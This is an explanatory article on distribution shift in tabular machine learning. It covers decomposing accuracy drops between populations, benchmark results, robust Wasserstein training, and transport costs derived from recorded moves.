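An income model trained in California loses about ten points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Some of that loss could come from a different mix of people, and some from similar people earning different incomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky separate the two parts in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023).

One can compare the outcomes of similar people only if such people live in both places. The method therefore uses a shared distribution S of the features, with a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities in the training data and the new data. To estimate S, it trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and gives the most weight to records whose origin the classifier cannot predict. It then goes from the old loss to the new one in three steps:

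$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_P(x)]\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_{S}[\ell_P(x)]\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_{S}[\ell_Q(x)]\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell_Q(x)].$$

Here ℓ_P(x) is the model's average loss on training records with features x, and ℓ_Q(x) is the same for the new data. Only the outcomes change in the middle step, and only the features change in the other two.

Suppose young people make up 80% of the training records but only 20% of the new ones. The model's error rate is 10% for the young and 20% for the old in the training data, and 14% and 30% in the new data. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Moving from the training age mix to the shared one raises the overall error rate from 12% to 15%, switching to the new error rates for each group raises it to 22%, and moving to the new age mix raises it to 26.8%. The second step, which reflects changed outcomes, accounts for 7 of the 14.8 points, or 47%.

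The split has limits that matter for choosing a cost. If the new data include people unlike any in the training data, the whole loss on them counts as a change in features, because the training data have no comparable outcomes. The split also measures harm to only one model, so a large shift that doesn't change that model's error rate counts as zero. Nor does the split identify the cause of a shift. It would report the clinic's flu epidemic as partly a change in outcomes, although flu causes the same fevers as before.

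### Places, years and populations

Liu and colleagues applied the split to seven shifts, using a model made of many decision trees (XGBoost):

| Task | Training data | New data | Drop in accuracy, points | Share from changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
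| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young | Mostly old | 11.2 | 0% |

The shift in the last row is artificial. Liu and colleagues changed the mix of ages among Californians so that only the distribution of the features would change.

They also looked at 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed outcomes caused more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs and more than 60% of it in 70%. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which the drop came mainly from changed outcomes. These figures cover only large drops, so they don't measure how common changed outcomes are among all shifts.

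In the one comparison between years, changed features caused most of the drop, unlike in the comparisons between places. A single pair of years is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to choose a transport cost for next year's data based on differences between states. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) argue in *TABRED* that the usual benchmarks underrepresent data that change over time, which are common in industry.

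The relation between features and outcome seems to change less between populations within one dataset. In five popular benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well as the best model trained on the smallest group, so the relation was largely the same in both groups.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health care, education and finance, and includes only tasks where the shift caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Even so, the median drop for a well-tuned tree model was about 5 points. The largest was 34.5 points, for predicting pupils' answers at new schools, and the smallest was 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region. The shift from California to Puerto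 Rico is therefore an extreme case of an income shift.

Across the 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, accuracy on the original population and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new population. Gardner and colleagues also found that models that do well on the original population tend to do well on the new one (a correlation of 0.81). Liu and colleagues found only a weak relation for most of their shifts. The findings are compatible because Gardner and colleagues pooled all tasks, and a task that is hard on one population tends to be hard on the other. Within the single pair of California and Oregon, where outcomes had changed, accuracy in one state explained only 4% of the variance in accuracy in the other.

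### Unrecorded causes

Outcomes often change between places because a model's features leave out something that affects them. *Week 2* (2025), a lecture on distribution shifts, gives the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment as $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model that has only the number of bedrooms cannot predict both. If location were among its features, the same gap would be a change in features. This is less of a problem for photographs, because the picture usually contains the information needed to label it.

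Liu and colleagues traced part of the Puerto Rico drop to a missing feature. They fitted an income model to each place on the shared distribution, then trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed most about college graduates who work at least 35 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on language, and the income data did not include English proficiency. Adding it from the original survey cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not noticeably help in South Dakota.

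*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains distribution shifts in general by an unrecorded variable U that differs between environments. If U affects only the outcome, which affects the features, the result is label shift. If U affects only the features, which affect the outcome, the result is covariate shift. But U usually affects both, and then the features, the labels and the relation between them can all change at once.

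A simulated regression illustrates this. Within each environment, the outcome rises with the feature X, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward because the environments differ in U. Invariant risk minimization and two other methods for several environments gave similarly wrong slopes. Adding summaries of X from each environment, such as its mean, gave a slope with the right sign, and adding a recorded variable related to U improved the predictions further.

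This may also explain a result in Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). On 16 tabular datasets, models that used all features did better than models that used only causal features, on both the original and the new populations. A feature that does not cause the outcome can still carry information about U. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that real tables are unlikely to meet its assumptions. A cost built on a causal graph depends on similar assumptions, so it should have to meet the same standard of proof.

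### How robust training did

The first version of WhyShift tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. Its robust methods reweight records or groups of records, and none uses a transport cost. They did well on three of the seven shifts and worse than other methods on the rest. The comparison somewhat favors the other methods, because the robust methods trained neural networks while many of the others used tree models, which tend to do better on tabular data. Tree models were competitive on the new data in six of the seven shifts, but they lost about as much accuracy as the other methods when the data changed.

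*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a revised and retitled version of an earlier paper, reports that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong describes an analysis, with the same result, of 10,000 robustly trained models, and adds that robust training was unreliable even for the worst-performing state.

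In his slides, Namkoong also compares a worst-case distribution with real states and concludes that they do not match. In one test, tree models trained on the worst-case distribution of a Kullback–Leibler method did better in the worst of 50 states but much worse overall, evidently because hardly any state resembles that distribution.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 methods, including Wasserstein training, on 7,650 pairs of states. The paper's own method writes each record as a sentence, uses a language model to turn the sentence into a list of numbers and trains a small network on those numbers. Among the pairs with a clear winner, this method beat every method that uses the original table in 85% of cases for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. Wasserstein training was therefore the best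 in at most 15%, 22% and 55% of cases, and those remaining cases also include wins by tree models and the other robust methods.

A result on house prices is slightly more favourable to Wasserstein training. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains on houses in eastern California and tests on houses in the west. The average error was $126,600 for ordinary training, $123,200 for Wasserstein training (less than 3% lower) and $106,900 for the paper's own method. Kullback–Leibler reweighting gave the same error as ordinary training.

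These studies mostly test standard ambiguity sets that nobody had fitted to the shift in question, and none of them shows that a better transport cost would fail. But they suggest that a default cost is likely to bring only a small gain on a real shift between places.

### What this means for labels

Label proportions differ at least slightly between almost any two real populations, and Gardner and colleagues found that drops in accuracy are associated with these differences. A feature-only cost rules out any change in label proportions, so it excludes nearly every complete shift in these benchmarks. It may still give useful protection against the part of a shift in which features move.

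A finite label cost makes the distance finite, but the adversary still flips the labels of the most confident predictions, wherever they lie in feature space. In Puerto Rico the changes were concentrated among graduates in certain jobs. The derivation of the robust logistic loss doesn't require the same label cost for every record, so a user could set a low cost for those graduates and a high one for everyone else. With a cost κ_i for record i, the adversary gains by flipping that record's label if its margin exceeds λκ_i. Namkoong's slides include a related experiment on the insurance shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance had changed most. Robust methods that let the outcome change only along with certain features performed very differently depending on which features the user chose.

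Some changes in outcome leave robust training with nothing to do. Suppose every rent rises by h while the features stay the same. With the squared cost for continuous outcomes, the budget must be κ²h² to reach this shift, and the formula for regression then gives a worst-case rise in the RMSE of

$$\kappa h\,\sqrt{\|\beta\|_*^2+1/\kappa^2}\;=\;h\,\sqrt{\kappa^2\|\beta\|_*^2+1}.$$

For a rise of 2 (in thousands of dollars) and coefficients of length 1, this is 4.47 at κ = 2 and 2.01 at κ = 0.1. The real damage is at most 2, so κ = 0.1 fits the shift almost exactly. As before, a low κ also brings the robust model close to ordinary least squares, which is the right answer here. This may be one reason ordinary training is so hard to beat on these benchmarks.

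### Prices from recorded moves

Benchmarks compare different people in different places, so they show how a population changed but don't match each record before the shift to one after it. Some datasets contain such matched records, for example when a hospital measures the same patients every year. *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) computes a transport cost from them.

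If d_k is the recorded move of pair k, from its old position to its new one, the method first averages the products of the moves' coordinates over K pairs:

$$\Sigma=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k d_k^\top .$$

It then uses a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = (I + ηΣ)⁻¹, which is squared Euclidean distance when η = 0. As η grows, the cost of moves in the recorded directions falls, while the cost of moves perpendicular to all of them stays the same. Naumann and colleagues set η to a number α divided by the average squared length of the recorded moves. If α = 100 and all the recorded moves lie along one line, the cost of a move along that line is 1/101 of its squared Euclidean distance.

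They tested whether the cost recovers who moved where. The air quality data contain hourly pollution and weather readings from an Italian city, and the appliance data contain sensor readings from a low-energy house. The method receives all readings taken at one hour of the day and all readings taken some hours later, without the dates, and has to match them. Five days with known matches supply the recorded moves. The table gives the average distance between the true and the predicted later reading:

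| Data and delay | Euclidean cost | Cost from five recorded moves | Cost from the same readings, paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 1 hour | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Air quality, 6 hours | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Appliances, 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Appliances, 6 hours | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.98 |

The recorded moves lowered the error in every case, and by much more than random pairs did, so the gain comes from knowing the moves and not just from the spread of the data. The gain relative to the Euclidean error was smaller for longer delays. On the appliance data, the error was 76% lower than the Euclidean error at a delay of one hour and 31% lower at six hours. A single recorded move lowered the error at every delay.

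The third test used the autumn migration of North American birds. From weekly positions alone, Euclidean transport matched many birds with positions far to the east or west. Adding the complete routes of four birds, which gave 47 recorded moves, produced matches that ran mostly from north to south. Naumann and colleagues show this result in maps and report no numerical error, although GPS trackers had also recorded the other birds' true routes.

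The bird test used a more flexible transport cost, in which the cost of moving in a given direction varies from place to place. A single matrix can't represent this variation. In a simulated test that rotated a cloud of points by 90 degrees, the matrix version reduced the error only from 1.33 to 1.06, while the flexible version reduced it to 0.10. In both the matrix version and the basic theory, a move costs the same as its reverse, so flying north in autumn costs as much as flying south.

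### The penalty that recorded moves would give

Naumann and colleagues do not train robust models. The penalty below is a derivation from their metric, not a result in their paper. Since Λ⁻¹ = I + ηΣ, the exact formula for linear regression with fixed outcomes gives

$$\|\beta\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{\|\beta\|^2+\eta\,\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}=\sqrt{\|\beta\|^2+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K(\beta\cdot d_k)^2}.$$

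The added term is η times the average squared change that the recorded moves cause in the prediction. For the coefficients 2 and 1 with η = 1, a recorded move of (1, −2) changes the prediction by 2 − 2 = 0, so the penalty stays at √5 ≈ 2.24. A recorded move of (1, 1) changes it by 3 and raises the penalty to √14 ≈ 3.74. Apart from the ordinary Euclidean penalty, training would therefore shrink the coefficients only in directions in which the data have drifted.

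Fixed outcomes are a poor assumption for most recorded moves, but the pairs also contain the change e_k in the outcome. If the cost treats the outcome as one more coordinate, the same calculation gives

$$\sqrt{\|\beta\|^2+1+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K(e_k-\beta\cdot d_k)^2}.$$

Now the penalty grows with changes in the model's error instead of changes in its prediction. If the outcome rose by 3 along with the move (1, 1), the penalty is √6 ≈ 2.45. If the outcome stayed the same, it is √15 ≈ 3.87. With a large η, training favours coefficients that predict changes in the outcome from changes in the features. Economists estimate such coefficients by regressing one set of changes on the other, which removes the effect of any unrecorded cause that stays constant for each person and adds a fixed amount to the outcome. This version seems much more promising than the one with fixed outcomes, but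 it needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Checking a cost against a recorded shift

Anyone who has two datasets from different conditions can check a proposed cost, even without pairs:

1. Compute the optimal transport discrepancy between the two datasets. This is the smallest budget that reaches the recorded shift. If it is infinite, the cost excludes the shift.
2. Split one dataset in two at random and compute the discrepancy between the halves. Sampling noise alone produces this much, and with many features it can be large.
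3. Train a model on the first dataset and compute its worst-case loss at the budget from step 1. Compare it with the model's actual loss on the second dataset.
4. Look at the worst-case records, and at how many labels the budget could change.

A worst-case loss far above the actual one means that the budget also admits much more harmful shifts. For linear regression with fixed outcomes, one can do step 3 by hand. Suppose every record moves by d. The required budget is dᵀΛd, and the rise in the worst-case RMSE is the square root of that budget times the penalty. The table uses the coefficients 2 and 1 again, and a cost computed from the same move d:

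| Recorded move | Largest real rise in RMSE | Worst case, Euclidean | Worst case, η = 1 | Worst case, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | 5.00 | 2.04 | 0.70 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Under Euclidean distance, reaching the harmless move (1, −2) takes a budget of 5, which also admits a move that raises the error by 5. Protecting against this shift would make the model much worse for no benefit. With η = 10, the same shift needs a budget of only 0.098, and the worst case is 0.70. The Euclidean cost was already nearly right for the move (1, 1), because that move points almost in the most harmful direction.

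The check is at least as useful for κ, the transport cost of changing a label. Suppose the cheapest plan between two states changes 15% of the labels and moves the features by 1 unit on average. The budget must then be 0.15κ + 1. At κ = 5 this is 1.75, which is enough to flip 35% of the labels if the adversary leaves the features alone. For any κ up to about 2.9, the budget is enough to flip at least half the labels, so the robust model does no better than one that ignores the features. Separate budgets for labels and features would cover the same shift while allowing only 15% of the labels to flip.

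One could pass the check by using a smaller budget than the shift requires. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* describes the trade-off, in which a smaller radius is less conservative but may leave the target distribution outside the set. A model can still do well on a distribution outside the set, but the worst-case loss no longer bounds its loss there.

### Past shifts and future ones

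A cost that passes the check fits a past shift but may not fit a different one. English proficiency mattered for the shift from California to Puerto Rico but not for the shift to South Dakota, so a cost built from one of these shifts would assign the wrong costs to the other. Naumann and colleagues say their method mainly requires a representative set of recorded moves. Their tests on hourly data meet this requirement easily because the five recorded moves come from the same shift as the moves to be predicted.

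Calibration on past data can also fail when conditions change. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, learned sets contained the true distribution in 95.6% of cases on a simple benchmark, close to the 95% target. When the context shifted, sets centred on a learned forecast contained an estimate of the true distribution in 70.3% of cases, while sets centred on the plain data did so in 88.8%.

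With several recorded shifts, one can at least test how well a cost carries over to new ones. A user with data from 50 states could choose the cost and the budget using 30 of them, then count how many of the other 20 fall within that budget. With ten years of data, the user could choose from the earlier years and test on the last few. If the later shifts need budgets many times larger than the earlier ones, the earlier shifts are a poor guide to the cost.

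A few labelled records from the new conditions may be more useful than a long history. Zeng and colleagues retrained their network on just 32 labelled records from the new state. For public insurance, this raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases. Liu and colleagues likewise found that choosing the settings with target data instead of source data notably improved robust methods. A user who can collect such a sample can use it to check the transport cost too, and it is the only sample that contains the shift the model will face.
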